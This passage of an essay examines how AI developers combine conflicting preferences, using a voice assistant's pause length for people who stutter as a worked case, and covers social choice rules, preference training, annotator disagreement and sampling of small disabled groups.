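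Errors of 4 to 6 points on a 100-point scale are small, and that scale measures something different from the utilities in the worked case. If an overestimate of 6.4 points carried over to those utilities, Medium would still win with the smaller group at 10%, but Short would win at 8%. The errors also ran in the same direction, so averaging the guesses of many fluent engineers would not remove them.

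### Judging a disability from inside and outside

Health economists have long disagreed about the same problem. They often measure the benefit of a treatment in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which multiply the length of a person's life by its quality, usually scored from 0 (dead) to 1 (full health). They disagree about who should supply the quality scores. NICE, which assesses treatments in England and Wales, recommends asking members of the public to value a condition from a description, while its Swedish counterpart prefers the values of people who have the condition.

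Patients often rate their own condition higher than the public does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the public values a year with some disability at 0.5, where 1 is full health, and people who have the disability value it at 0.8. A cure then adds 0.5 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) per year by the public's values but only 0.2 by the patients'. A treatment that gives a disabled person ten more years of life without curing the disability adds 5 QALYs by the public's values and 8 by the patients'. Using the public's values therefore makes curing disabled people look more worthwhile, and keeping them alive less worthwhile, than using the patients' values. *Whom should we ask?* (Helgesson, Ernstsson and colleagues, 2020) collects the arguments from 82 publications. Some people who favor the public's values and some who favor the patients' claim that their choice protects patients, and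 both claims can be true for different treatments.

According to *Defining health-related quality of life for young wheelchair users*, the public misjudges disability partly because people who assess a hypothetical condition think more about the change from their present health than about the years afterwards, in which people adapt. In an example from Helgesson and colleagues, a cyclist who becomes paraplegic takes up vigorous exercise in a wheelchair. People may also overlook differences between conditions they haven't experienced. Paralysis down one side of the body may seem to a healthy person almost as bad as the same paralysis with a loss of language, because both seem terrible, but being able to speak makes an enormous difference to the patient.

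In the worked case, this blurring could do more harm than a gloomy view of stuttering. Medium beats Short only if the smaller group gains more than 36 points from the longer wait. An engineer who thinks life with a stutter is miserable whatever the assistant does might score Short at 10 and Medium at 30. That is a gain of only 20 points, so she would choose Short and the assistant would interrupt people who stutter, even though she feels very sorry for them.

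Patients can be wrong too, because they may forget what full health is like or find it hard to admit how ill they are. Supporters of public values add that taxpayers should decide how to spend their own money, and that patients have a vested interest. Helgesson and colleagues reply to the last point that patients' higher ratings of their own health tend to make a treatment look less valuable, which is the opposite of what a patient trying to get it funded would want.

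Both sides have appealed to the veil of ignorance. A US expert panel in the 1990s used it to support public values, because members of the public don't know which illnesses they will have. Another author used Harsanyi's version to support patients' values. This second use is closer to Harsanyi's own argument, because his observer must judge each position by the tastes of the person in it, not by her own.

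Helgesson and colleagues tentatively conclude that patients are the more accurate source because they know more about the condition. They treat who should control the budget as a separate question. A company can likewise ask people who stutter what it is like when an assistant cuts them off, and still let a wider group decide how to weigh that against making other people wait.

### When people have learned to expect little

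People sometimes want less because they have had less. Philosophers call these adaptive preferences. Sen's cheerful disabled person, who has learned to expect little, is an example. Suppose that after years of interruptions, the smaller group in the worked case rates Short at 30 instead of 10. Short's average is then 75, above Medium's 74.4, so the company chooses Short and keeps interrupting this group, even though it asked the right people and believed their answers.

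Supporters of public health values use the starker example of the happy slave. They argue that slavery harms a slave's real interests even if he prefers it to freedom, so his contentment is a poor guide to how good his life is. By the same reasoning, the company might replace the reported 30 with the 10 it believes is correct.

The reply is that discounting disabled people's reports is itself a bias. Someone who explains away a disabled person's contentment as lowered expectations has usually assumed that the disability is as bad as it looks from outside, which is the point in dispute. Some publications in Helgesson and colleagues' review warn that the public may be prejudiced against disabled people, and others suggest that disabled people may come to understand health better. In *Preference-based measures of health-related quality of life in congenital mobility impairment*, for example,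 young wheelchair users defined quality of life partly by achievement, independence and the ability to adapt, which the standard questionnaires do not explicitly measure. Non-disabled people have also adapted to their circumstances. A fluent user who finds a one-second wait unbearable has got used to quick replies, but nobody proposes to correct her rating.

How a person adapted affects how we should interpret their rating of their life. Someone who has acquired new skills or found new activities has a better life than before, so their higher rating is accurate. Someone else may give the same rating for a worse reason, such as having given up hope. The distinction is not always clear. Helgesson and colleagues found "heightened stoicism", in which people make their happiness depend only on what they think they can achieve, among the arguments for both sides. People born with a disability also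 seem to adapt better than people who become disabled later, which could reflect skill or never having known anything else.

A company choosing a pause can avoid much of this dispute because people can try a setting, unlike a disability. It could give users Medium for a month, then ask them to rate both settings. If their rating of Short falls from 30 to 10 once they are used to finishing their sentences, they have corrected it themselves. If it stays at 30, the company has much less reason to overrule them.

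### Disabled raters and annotators

*Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha, 2025) compared disabled people's judgements of social media comments with those of non-disabled people. The researchers collected 200 comments and classed 175 as ableist, meaning prejudiced against disabled people. They asked 130 disabled and 60 non-disabled people in the United States to rate up to ten comments each on ten-point scales.

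| Average rating | Disabled raters | Non-disabled raters |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of ableist comments | 7.07 | 6.01 |
| Ableism of ableist comments | 7.15 | 6.19 |
| Toxicity of other comments | 2.55 | 2.44 |
| Ableism of other comments | 2.23 | 2.25 |

The two groups rated the other comments almost the same, so the disabled raters were not simply harsher overall. But the gap may be larger here than in everyday online speech, because the researchers found many of the comments by searching for posts in which disabled people had called something ableist.

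The study also tested AI models, mostly 2024 versions. Google's Gemini rated the ableist comments 5.49 for ableism, lower than even the non-disabled raters did. Anthropic's Claude rated them 8.23, higher than the disabled raters did. Claude also gave 6.6 to a comment explaining that a certain word is a slur against people with dwarfism, which disabled raters rated 1.33. A moderation system that made the same error could remove disabled people's own objections to abuse.

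In the stuttered speech dataset described earlier, the original annotators, who apparently did not stutter, surprisingly marked too much speech as stuttering. *Disability-First AI Dataset Annotation* (Tang, Li and Wu, 2026) compared their labels with those of researchers who stutter. The original annotators had labelled 251 clips as containing a block where the researchers found none, and had missed 67 blocks that the researchers did find. An AI professional who stutters said that the original labels followed "a rigid playbook", in which any pause was a block, even when the speaker was only thinking.

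The researchers who stutter prioritized clips on which all the original annotators agreed, and they still changed more than a quarter of the labels. So agreement among annotators is weak evidence that they are right if none of them has the relevant experience. Tang and colleagues then designed new annotation guidelines with people who stutter and with speech therapists. The guidelines tell annotators to pay attention to breathing and pauses, and they warn developers against trimming stretches without speech from training recordings, because this could remove the silent blocks that an assistant most needs to learn about.

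Even people who stutter and therapists who specialised in stuttering labelled some of the same recordings differently. For example, one annotator heard a stretched sound in the word "working" where another heard ordinary speech.

In *Common Sense or Ableism?*, Halevy, Wenzel and colleagues (2026) found even less agreement. They examined 900 questions from three datasets that developers use to test AI models for common sense. One question asks what a light breakfast before work would avoid, and the official answer is a full stomach. For someone with long COVID, which often affects digestion, indigestion may be a likelier answer. Five of the paper's seven authors marked questions whose official answer would be impossible or extremely unlikely for a person with autism, long COVID or impaired vision. Some of these authors have one of those disabilities themselves.

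At least one annotator with the relevant disability objected to about 15.5% of the questions. Both annotators with that disability objected to at most 2%, for any disability in any dataset. Agreement was generally higher between autistic annotators and between those with long COVID, but still low. Annotators with impaired vision hardly agreed at all, perhaps because glasses correct their sight in most situations. The 15.5% are best treated as possible problems to investigate. The lower figure is not a reliable count of real problems either, because two people with the same diagnosis can run into different obstacles.

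Disagreement within a group can also change which setting a rule picks. Suppose the smaller group in the worked case is half people who stutter and half people who use speech devices, and the two halves have different needs.

| Setting | Fluent users (90%) | People who stutter (5%) | Speech-device users (5%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short wait | 80 | 15 | 5 | 73 |
| Medium wait | 76 | 80 | 40 | **74.4** |
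| Long wait | 65 | 50 | 90 | 65.5 |

The smaller group's average for each setting is the same as before, so the average rule still picks Medium. But Medium now leaves speech-device users at 40, so a floor of 50 rules it out and only Long passes. A company that surveyed the 10% and recorded only their average would not know that Medium leaves some of them below the floor.

### How many people to ask

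A company that surveys a random sample of its users will learn very little about small groups. If a group makes up 1% of users, a panel of 100 has a 37% chance of including none of them (0.99^100). A panel of 1,000 would include about 10, which is too few for a useful estimate. If their ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, the average of 10 ratings has a margin of error of about 14 points. If 5 of the 10 prefer Long, the true share in the group could be from about 19% to 81%.

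Panels are often less representative than a random sample. Suppose the survey about pauses is a voice call that cuts people off, so the smaller group makes up only 2% of those who finish it instead of 10%. Short then averages 78.6 and Medium 75.7, and the company picks Short, even though everyone who answered did so accurately. Smaller errors can combine to produce the same result. Medium still wins if the group makes up 8% of the panel, or if it makes up 10% but the company overestimates the value of Short to them by 6.4 points. If the company makes both errors, Short wins.

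The usual remedy is to oversample, which means recruiting more members of a small group than its share of the population would call for. For a 1% group, the company might recruit 200 members and 800 other users. The margin of error for the group's average rating would fall from about 14 points to about 3. To estimate the average for all users, the company must weight the answers so that each group counts in proportion to its real size. Each member of the small group would count as 0.05 of a person and everyone else as about 1.24.

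Oversampling helps the company learn what the group wants, but after reweighting the group has no more influence on the average than before. At 1% of users, it would still lose to the fluent majority under the average rule. The worst-off rule and the floor rule don't need weights. They need a good estimate of how each group fares, which oversampling provides. To reweight, the company also has to get the group's true share of users from a source other than the panel. If that source is usage records that leave out people who have given up, reweighting will bring back the error it was meant to remove.

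Recruiting enough people is hard even for organisations that specialise in disability. For *The AI Quagmire*, Silverman, Whistler and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,735 US adults for the American Foundation for the Blind. More than 15 disability organisations helped develop the survey, which people could take online, by phone or in American Sign Language. Of the 1,070 disabled participants, 368 were blind or had low vision, but only 31 had a speech disability and 9 had an intellectual disability. The survey also covered only people who already used AI at least occasionally.

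Even so, the sample was large enough to show that disabled users are not simply more critical of AI. Disabled people who used AI captions thought them less accurate than non-disabled users did, but those who used AI image descriptions thought them more accurate. Their higher opinion of the descriptions does not prove that the descriptions are good, because a blind user may have no way to notice a mistake.

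Oversampling also requires the company to know who belongs to the group. Trewin, Basson and colleagues (2019), in *Considerations for AI Fairness for People with Disabilities*, point out that collecting data on disability can be difficult for developers and dangerous for the people who disclose it. The company may be able to do without a diagnosis by asking people how often an assistant interrupts them. This would also identify users who pause for other reasons.

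### Asking the public for principles

Some developers have asked the public for general principles instead of ratings. In constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, which an AI system uses to give feedback on a model's answers during training. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), a project involving Anthropic, members of the public suggested principles and voted on them. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias than one trained on a standard constitution.

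This method is easier for outsiders to inspect than thousands of separate ratings. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that it is a kind of majority rule, because the principles that most participants choose govern the model. This puts small groups at a disadvantage. A principle that matters only to people who stutter, for example, would need the votes of people who have never thought about it. A panel of 1,000 would include about ten people who stutter and could explain why it matters.

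General principles can also hide a conflict. Most people would probably vote for an assistant that responds promptly, and also for one that disabled people can use, but those votes wouldn't settle how long the assistant should wait before responding. *Collective Constitutional AI* acknowledges that the project left trade-offs between conflicting principles to the model, and that choosing them would need much more human input. It also suggests that participants should have seen examples of how a model behaves. Dong and colleagues' participants, by contrast, had to say how many wrongful rejections they would accept for a faster decision, and their answers showed the difference between claimants and non-claimants.

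OpenAI funded similar experiments under the name Democratic Inputs to AI, and a later paper, *Chain of Alignment* (2024), is about integrating "public will" with expert intelligence. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, as of June 2026 major developers had clearly explored such methods but did not seem to have adopted them meaningfully. A company that runs such an exercise without committing to the result may learn from the participants, but it gives them no authority.

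### Ratings that change

All these methods assume that people have a preference to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many ratings used in preference training do not reflect a preference. The paper compares pairs of ratings that the same person gave to the same or very similar material, on a scale from 0 to 100. In one dataset, 20% of the pairs differed by at least 15 points, and in another, 36% did. One annotator saw an AI system answer "Hello" with a routine greeting three times, and rated the answer 10, 50 and 100.

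They sort unreliable ratings by cause, because each cause needs a different remedy. Some people have no opinion and answer only because the task requires it, as may have happened with the greeting. A developer should give such answers little or no weight. Others form an opinion on the spot, based on what they happen to notice. One annotator rated a neutral answer about whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Better questions may help in these cases. Other ratings are mistakes in doing the task.

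When Ghafouri and colleagues removed inconsistent annotators from a dataset about harmful requests, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful flipped for 18.6% of the requests. The more consistent half of the annotators also rated requests as more harmful, by about 13 points on average, so the inconsistency did not simply cancel out. But the consistent annotators may not be right, since someone who gives nearly everything 100 will also look very consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether filtering ratings this way produces better models.

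Consistency tests also miss people who understand a question differently. Suppose a survey asks how "responsive" an assistant is. A fluent user may take the word to mean quick, while a woman who stutters may take it to mean responding to what she actually said. Each could give the same rating every week, and the company would still be averaging ratings of two different things.

Filtering is riskier for people whose needs vary. In Lea and colleagues' survey, most respondents who stutter said their speech changes from day to day. One of them might reasonably prefer Medium on Monday and Long on Friday, after a week of difficult phone calls. If a company asks her the same question on both days, her preference will seem unstable, and the company might exclude her as an inconsistent rater. If it also asks how she was speaking each day, it may find that she consistently prefers an assistant that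 lets her finish.

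## Combining conflicting preferences into one behaviour

Even if everyone on the company's list gave an honest, well-informed answer, the answers would still conflict. For every 90 users who rank Short first, 10 rank it last, and the assistant needs one setting. The company can use the average rule to choose one only if it knows people's utilities, which are hard to state and easily disputed. Comparisons are much easier to give, since almost anyone can say which of two pauses they prefer. Developers therefore mostly collect comparisons, and how they combine them affects who gets what they want.

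### Arrow's theorem

In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that when there are at least three options, the only methods of combining people's rankings that meet four desirable conditions are dictatorships, in which one person's preferences always prevail. Conitzer and colleagues describe these conditions. First, the method must work whatever rankings people submit. Second, it must produce a complete and consistent ranking, so that if A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C. Third, if everyone ranks A above B, the result must too. Fourth, whether A ends up above B must depend only on how people rank those two options, not on what they think of a third.

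The usual solution is to drop the last condition. That leaves many methods, which can give different results. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, 23 voters rank three options.

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The Borda count gives an option two points for each voter who ranks it first and one point for each who ranks it second. C gets 25 points, B gets 24 and A gets 20, so the ranking is C, B, A.

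Instant runoff removes the option with the fewest first-place votes, which is C with 6. Four of C's supporters then move to A and two move to B. A beats B 12 to 11, so the ranking is A, B, C.

A method called ranked pairs compares the options two at a time. A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8, which is a cycle. Ranked pairs ignores the narrowest win, A's over B, which leaves the ranking B, C, A. Each option therefore wins under one of the three methods, even though the votes are the same.

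In the voice assistant case, 90% of users share a ranking, so there is no cycle and all three methods pick Short. Per 100 users, the Borda count gives Short 180 points, Medium 100 and Long 20. The average rule picks Medium because it also takes into account how much each group gains or loses. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to the average rule because it uses more than rankings.

### Why preference training works like a Borda count

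Standard preference training also starts from comparisons. It assumes that each response y has a score r(y), and that a rater prefers y to another response z with probability

P(y beats z) = σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

This is the Bradley–Terry model. If two responses have equal scores, each wins half the time, and if one leads by 2, it wins 88% of the time. Developers choose the scores that minimise the sum, over all comparisons, of

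log(1 + e^(−(r(winner) − r(loser)))).

Each term is small if the scores predicted the winner and large if they didn't. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), gives a short proof that these scores rank responses in the same order as the Borda count.

At the minimum, a tiny change to any one score makes no difference to the total. Setting the derivative with respect to r(y) to zero gives

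average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of the share of raters who prefer y to z.

The left side is the win rate that the scores predict for y against a randomly chosen response, and the right side is y's actual win rate, which is its Borda count expressed as a proportion. Replacing r(y) on the left with a variable t gives a function that always rises with t and is the same for every response. So a response with a higher win rate must also have a higher score.

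In the worked case, suppose everyone always picks the setting they prefer. Short then wins 90% of its comparisons, Medium 50% and Long 10%. The best-fitting scores are about 1.63, 0 and −1.63. They predict that Short beats Medium 84% of the time and Long 96% of the time. The true figure is 90% for both, and the two predictions average 90%, as the equation requires. The scores would be the same if the smaller group lost 5 points under Short instead of 50.

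The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a separate score for each response. Real scoring models have to generalise from limited data, so they only approximate a Borda count. Some developers also replace the raters' answers about each pair with the majority's verdict before training, so a 90 to 10 split becomes 100 to 0 and the smaller group's answers are lost. According to Halpern and colleagues, training then ranks responses by how many others they beat in a majority vote, known as the Copeland rule.

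Medium is the obvious compromise, but with these two rankings it can't win under the Borda count while more than half of users put Short first. Halpern and colleagues say that the Borda count tends to favour broadly acceptable responses over divisive ones, but it doesn't do so here.

The Borda count also breaks Arrow's last condition. This matters for language models because their candidate responses often include several paraphrases of the same answer. Suppose the company adds nine versions of Medium that have a faint click, which everyone slightly dislikes. Short still wins 90% of its comparisons. Medium beats all nine clicking versions every time, so its win rate rises from 50% to 91% and it becomes the winner, even though nobody has changed their mind about Short and Medium. The near-duplicates help the smaller group here, but nine clicking versions of Short would have helped Short.

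### What comparisons reveal about strength

People don't always pick the option they prefer, and how inconsistent they are tells us something about how much they care. Someone who is almost indifferent between two pauses will answer nearly at random, but will usually give the same answer when they have a lot at stake.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study how much this helps. They put utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and assume that each person prefers y to z with probability σ(β(u(y) − u(z))), where β measures how closely choices follow utilities. At β = 4, a fluent user in the worked case would pick Short over Medium only 54% of the time, while someone in the smaller group would pick Medium over Short 88% of the time, so Medium narrowly wins under the Borda count. When β is above about 4.2, fluent users choose Short consistently enough for it to win.

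Gölz and colleagues measure the loss by what they call distortion. They divide the best average utility that any policy could achieve by the average that a training method achieves, and take the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 2 means that the method can lose half of the achievable average. They prove that if each user makes only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

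(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)).

This is about 1.08 at β = 1, 2.07 at β = 4 and 5 at β = 10. No method can avoid it, because populations with different utilities can produce the same comparisons.

The table shows how distortion grows when β is large. Developers usually penalise a model for moving far from its original behaviour, and this penalty makes the guarantee for standard training much worse.

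| Method | Free to change the model | Must stay close to the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard preference training | Between about β and a multiple of β² | At least exponential in β, or unlimited, depending on how developers pick the pairs |
| Nash learning | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| Best possible with one comparison per user | About β/2 | About β/2 |

Nash learning, the method with the best possible guarantee, uses direct comparisons instead of scores. It looks for a mix of responses that no other mix would beat on average in those comparisons. But if everyone in the worked case answers consistently, Short beats each alternative by 90 to 10, so Nash learning also picks Short.

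These are worst cases, and the company's loss is far smaller. It gets an average of 73 from Short instead of 74.4 from Medium, a ratio of 1.02. The ratio is so close to 1 partly because it measures only the average, so it hardly reflects that one user in ten gets 10 points instead of 60.

Asking each person the same questions repeatedly could help. Gölz and colleagues note that if a person gave many independent answers to each comparison, developers could work out her utilities, apart from a constant added to all of them. But if she remembers her first answer and repeats it, the later answers add no information.

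### Letting a random user decide

The company could instead draw one user at random and adopt that person's favourite setting. This gives a 90% chance of Short and a 10% chance of Long. Fluent users get an expected score of 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 65 = 78.5, and the others get 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 70 = 16. The average across all users is 72.25, which is lower than if the company always chose Short. The method never picks Medium, because Medium is nobody's favourite.

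The main advantage of drawing one person's name at random and following that person's preferences is that nobody can gain by lying. If the company draws your name, you get what you asked for, and otherwise your answer makes no difference.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that a random decider can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible welfare. This happens when a small group has a very strong preference and almost everyone else has a weak preference the other way, as with the pause. They also estimate the loss from real choices in four areas. The margin in the table is the average gap between the majority and minority shares on a question.

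| Data | Welfare lost with a random decider | Average majority margin |
|---|---|---|
| Who should receive a kidney | 15.7% | 0.66 |
| Responses from language models | 26.0% | 0.60 |
| Where to send donated food | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Whom a self-driving car should save | 41.8% | 0.41 |

Wojtowicz and colleagues measure welfare as the gain over choosing an option at random, which makes losses look larger than they would if measured from zero. In the worked case, a random decider loses 2.9% of the best average measured from zero, but 63% of the gain over picking a setting at random. The percentages in the table are therefore shares of the possible gain, not of total welfare. Even so, 41.8% of that gain is a lot to give up for honest answers.

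Under the paper's assumptions, and if raters always choose what they prefer, standard preference training gives people the same expected welfare as drawing a random rater for each question and following that person's choice. This result applies to a model that picks responses as often as their scores imply, but developers can train the model to favour high scores more strongly. With scores of 1.63 for Short and 0 for Medium, training at strength 1 multiplies the odds of Short over Medium by about 5, and training at strength 3 multiplies them by about 135. As the strength increases, the model less often does what a minority of raters wanted.

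### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, brought the worst-off rule into preference training. They prove that a single scoring model can't represent diverse preferences adequately, and they fit several instead. Since the comparisons don't come labelled by group, their method alternates between estimating which group each set of answers came from and refitting each group's scores. It then looks for the policy π that maximises

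min over groups k of [average of rₖ(y) when π produces the responses],

minus a penalty for moving far from the original model. They tested the method on GPT-2 and on Tulu2-7B, a larger language model.

If the scores in the worked case were utilities, the rule would pick Long, where the worse-off group has 65. But we can only learn the differences between a group's utilities from comparisons, so we have to choose where each group's scale starts. If each group's favourite setting scores 0, its other scores show how much it loses by not getting its favourite. The rule then picks Medium, because the largest loss is smallest there. Neither group's preferences have changed, but a technical choice about where to put zero has replaced Rawls's concern for whoever is worst off with a concern for whoever gives up most.

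The method also has practical problems. *MPO* (2025) reports that balancing several competing objectives makes training unstable, and that fitting several scoring models takes a lot of computing. It proposes a way to combine models trained on different preferences that needs less computing.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give every group on a list a guarantee relative to the best fixed policy for that group, instead of raising whichever group has the lowest score. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. But the model must be given each user's group memberships, because it can behave differently for different groups. A company that wants a single behaviour for everyone can't use it.

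### Limiting harm while maximising the average

Wojtowicz and colleagues propose a version of the floor rule for AI training. If Uₙ is person n's utility and wₙ is that person's weight, the developer chooses the behaviour that

maximises w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + w_N U_N, provided that Uₙ ≥ bₙ for every person n.

The limit bₙ is the least that person n may end up with. If every limit is zero, nobody does worse than they would with a model that chooses at random. The developer can also set limits for groups, using each group's average. The worst-off rule is the special case in which everyone has the same limit, set to the highest level that some behaviour can satisfy.

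The solution also maximises an ordinary weighted sum in which anyone who would otherwise fall below the limit gets extra weight. Suppose the smaller group in the worked case is only 1% of users, so that the average rule picks Short. The company sets a limit of 50 for that group and lets the assistant vary its behaviour from one request to the next. The best solution is then to use Medium for 80% of requests and Short for the rest, which gives the smaller group exactly 50 and fluent users 76.8. This mix would also maximise the average if each member of the smaller group counted as about eight people.

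That solution also shows a weakness of limits on averages. An assistant that uses Short for one request in five satisfies the limit, but it still regularly interrupts people, and they can't predict when. A company could avoid this by applying the limit to every request, which would mean using Medium throughout.

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested several harm limits using the choices of 2,387 people who had compared language model responses. Maximising average welfare, standard training and the random decider all left some people worse off than random choices would have. The harm limits kept everyone above the chosen level, but average welfare fell further as the limits became stricter. Most of that loss came from protecting a small number of people. Everyone else would have gained if the developers had never included them, so the majority has a reason to want fewer people counted.

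The researchers calculated these results from estimated preferences and did not test a newly trained model with people. The estimates correctly predicted 87.8% of the choices held back for testing about kidneys and 74.5% of those about language models, but only 60.1% of those about self-driving cars, where guessing would get 50%. A promise that no individual falls below a limit means little if the developer has a poor estimate of what that individual wants.

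The method also assumes that a person's utility is a weighted sum of chosen features of the response. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees are only approximate if those features leave out something people care about. For instance, if the only features were speed, accuracy and tone, the calculation could place a man who uses a speech device above his limit even though he never got to finish a sentence.

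### Strategic answers

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showed in the 1970s that when at least three options can win, any rule that picks a single winner from people's rankings is either a dictatorship or open to manipulation. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) lists this theorem among the field's foundational results. The theorem does not apply to the random decider, because it leaves the choice to chance.

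The example of the 23 voters shows how manipulation works. C wins the Borda count with 25 points to B's 24. If two of the nine voters who rank the options B, C, A pretended that C was their last choice, C would fall to 23 points, A would rise to 22, and B would win with 24.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that in standard training, when raters answer with some randomness, each of them gains by exaggerating how much they care. In the worked case at β = 4, honest fluent users pick Short over Medium only 54% of the time, which lets Medium win. If they always picked Short, Short would win easily. The smaller group could do little to counter this, because its members already pick Medium over Short 88% of the time.

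People can still misreport their preferences when asked for utilities. Under the average rule, fluent users could get Short by rating Medium at 74 instead of 76. Under a floor of 50, members of the smaller group could rate Medium at 49 and get Long, which they prefer. The worst-off rule is even easier to exploit if it applies to individuals, since one fluent user could impose Short on everyone by rating Medium and Long at 0.

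| Rule | Picks | Needs to know | Manipulation | A small group with much at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | Short | Which of two options each person prefers | Pays only with three or more options | Loses whenever others outvote it |
| Borda count, standard training | Short | Rankings or comparisons | Rank a rival last, exaggerate, add near-duplicates | Counts for little more than its size |
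| Random decider | Short (90%) or Long (10%) | Each person's favourite | Never pays | Gets its favourite as often as its share of users |
| Average rule | Medium | Comparable utilities and group sizes | Exaggerate differences | Wins if its total gain is larger |
| Worst-off rule | Long | Who is worse off than whom under each option | Claim to be badly off | Gets priority while it is worst off |
| Average with a floor of 50 | Medium | Comparable utilities and a floor | Claim to fall below the floor | Has protection up to the floor |

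The rules that help a small group most therefore rely most on what people say about their own lives, which they can misreport. A company can reduce this problem by measuring harm directly, for example by counting how often an assistant cuts off real requests. That count is harder to fake than a low rating for Medium. People also need a reason to lie and some idea of what others will say, and a rater who is paid by the task may have neither.

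### Who draws the groups

A rule that protects groups can fail if someone draws the groups badly. Suppose the smaller group in the worked case is 5% of users, and the company decides to protect the worst-off age group. If people who need longer pauses are equally common at every age, each age group averages 76.5 with Short, 75.2 with Medium and 65.25 with Long. The company would pick Short and could truthfully say that no age group would be better off with another setting.

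Smaller groups can reveal hidden harm, as when the average for the 10% concealed the needs of people who use speech devices. But very small groups bring back the problem of a single user controlling the worst-off rule, and their averages are harder to estimate. Under the guarantee that Brodkey and colleagues prove, a group of 1% of users requires about ten times as many users overall as a group of 10% for the same precision. Their method allows groups to overlap, though someone must list the groups before training starts. The company could therefore protect older people and people who stutter by listing those two groups, without creating a separate one for older people who stutter.

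Chakraborty and colleagues find groups in the data rather than relying on familiar categories. But the developer still has to choose how many groups to look for, and if the number is too low, a small group could end up inside a larger one.

Members of the same demographic group may also disagree with one another. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a model's responses to prompts about gender. Agreement about toxicity within groups defined by gender, ethnicity or politics ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. A model trained to please the average member of such a group could still displease many of its members.

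### Keeping or removing disagreement

Ali and colleagues also tested whether the way developers handle disagreement between raters changes the resulting model. On average, about three people had rated each response on a five-point scale, and they disagreed in about 85% of cases. The researchers prepared the toxicity ratings in five ways and used each version to train seven language models.

| Treatment of disagreement | Reduction in toxicity score |
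|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings | 0.229 |
| Take the majority's rating | 0.158 |
| Use one person's rating | 0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous ratings | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than keeping only the majority rating. Part of that advantage could come from having more training data, since the other methods leave at most one rating per response. Lack of data is an even more likely explanation for the poor result from keeping only unanimous ratings, which discards most of the responses. But averaging also leaves one rating per response, and it did almost as well as keeping them all. This suggests the minority's ratings contained useful information that majority voting removed.

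The strength of people's opinions mattered too. When Ali and colleagues collapsed the five-point scale into a choice between agreeing and disagreeing, the reduction in toxicity fell from 0.242 to 0.198. Developers can therefore ask people how strongly they feel to recover some of the information that simple comparisons lose.

The AI model GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of the trained models' responses and agreed with human experts 85% of the time. The researchers didn't ask the people who had disagreed with the majority whether they were happier with the result, so a lower toxicity score doesn't mean that they were. The researchers compared raters by gender, ethnicity and politics but not by disability, so the experiment doesn't show whether keeping every rating would make a model serve disabled people better.

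## One behaviour for everyone or different behaviour for different users

The company has to combine preferences only if everyone must get the same behaviour. An assistant that could use a different wait for each user would give fluent users Short, worth 80 to them, and the others Long, worth 70. The average would be 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 70 = 79, compared with 74.4 for Medium. Each group would get its favourite setting, so the company would not have to compare their utilities and nobody would gain by exaggerating. But the assistant would have to match each user with the right wait.

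### When the assistant misjudges a user

Suppose the assistant fails to recognise a share e of the users who need more time, and treats them as fluent. These users get Short, which is worth 10 to them, while the rest of their group gets a value of 70. The group's average is therefore 70(1 − e) + 10e = 70 − 60e.

When e exceeds 1/12, or about 8%, this average falls below 65, the lowest utility under Long. The worst-off rule, applied to groups, then favours going back to Long for everyone. When e exceeds 1/6, or about 17%, the average also falls below the 60 the group would get if everyone had Medium.

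The company could easily miss this, because average satisfaction across all users is 79 − 6e, which stays above Medium's 74.4 until e reaches about 77%. If the assistant misjudges half the people who need more time, the overall average is still 76, so personalisation looks like a success even though the smaller group's average is 40 and half its members are at 10.

The assistant can limit the damage by using Medium when it is unsure. Short is best for a user whose probability of needing more time is below about 7.4%, Long is best if it is above about 52%, and Medium is best in between. These are the same thresholds the engineer used for her own future. For a new user, the assistant's only estimate of this probability is the group's share, 10%, so it should start with Medium.

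Real error rates could be high. Tang and colleagues point out that a person who stutters can sound fluent by replacing every word they would block on, so an assistant that listens for stuttering may miss someone who is working hard to avoid it. In Lea and colleagues' survey, 34 of the 61 people who stutter said their speech changed during the day, so a correct judgement in the morning may be wrong by the evening. Audio processing may also cause errors, and *Audio Preprocessing Effects on Stuttering Detection* (2026) reports no earlier study that measured how it affects the detection of each type of stuttering.

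### Settings, questions and guesses

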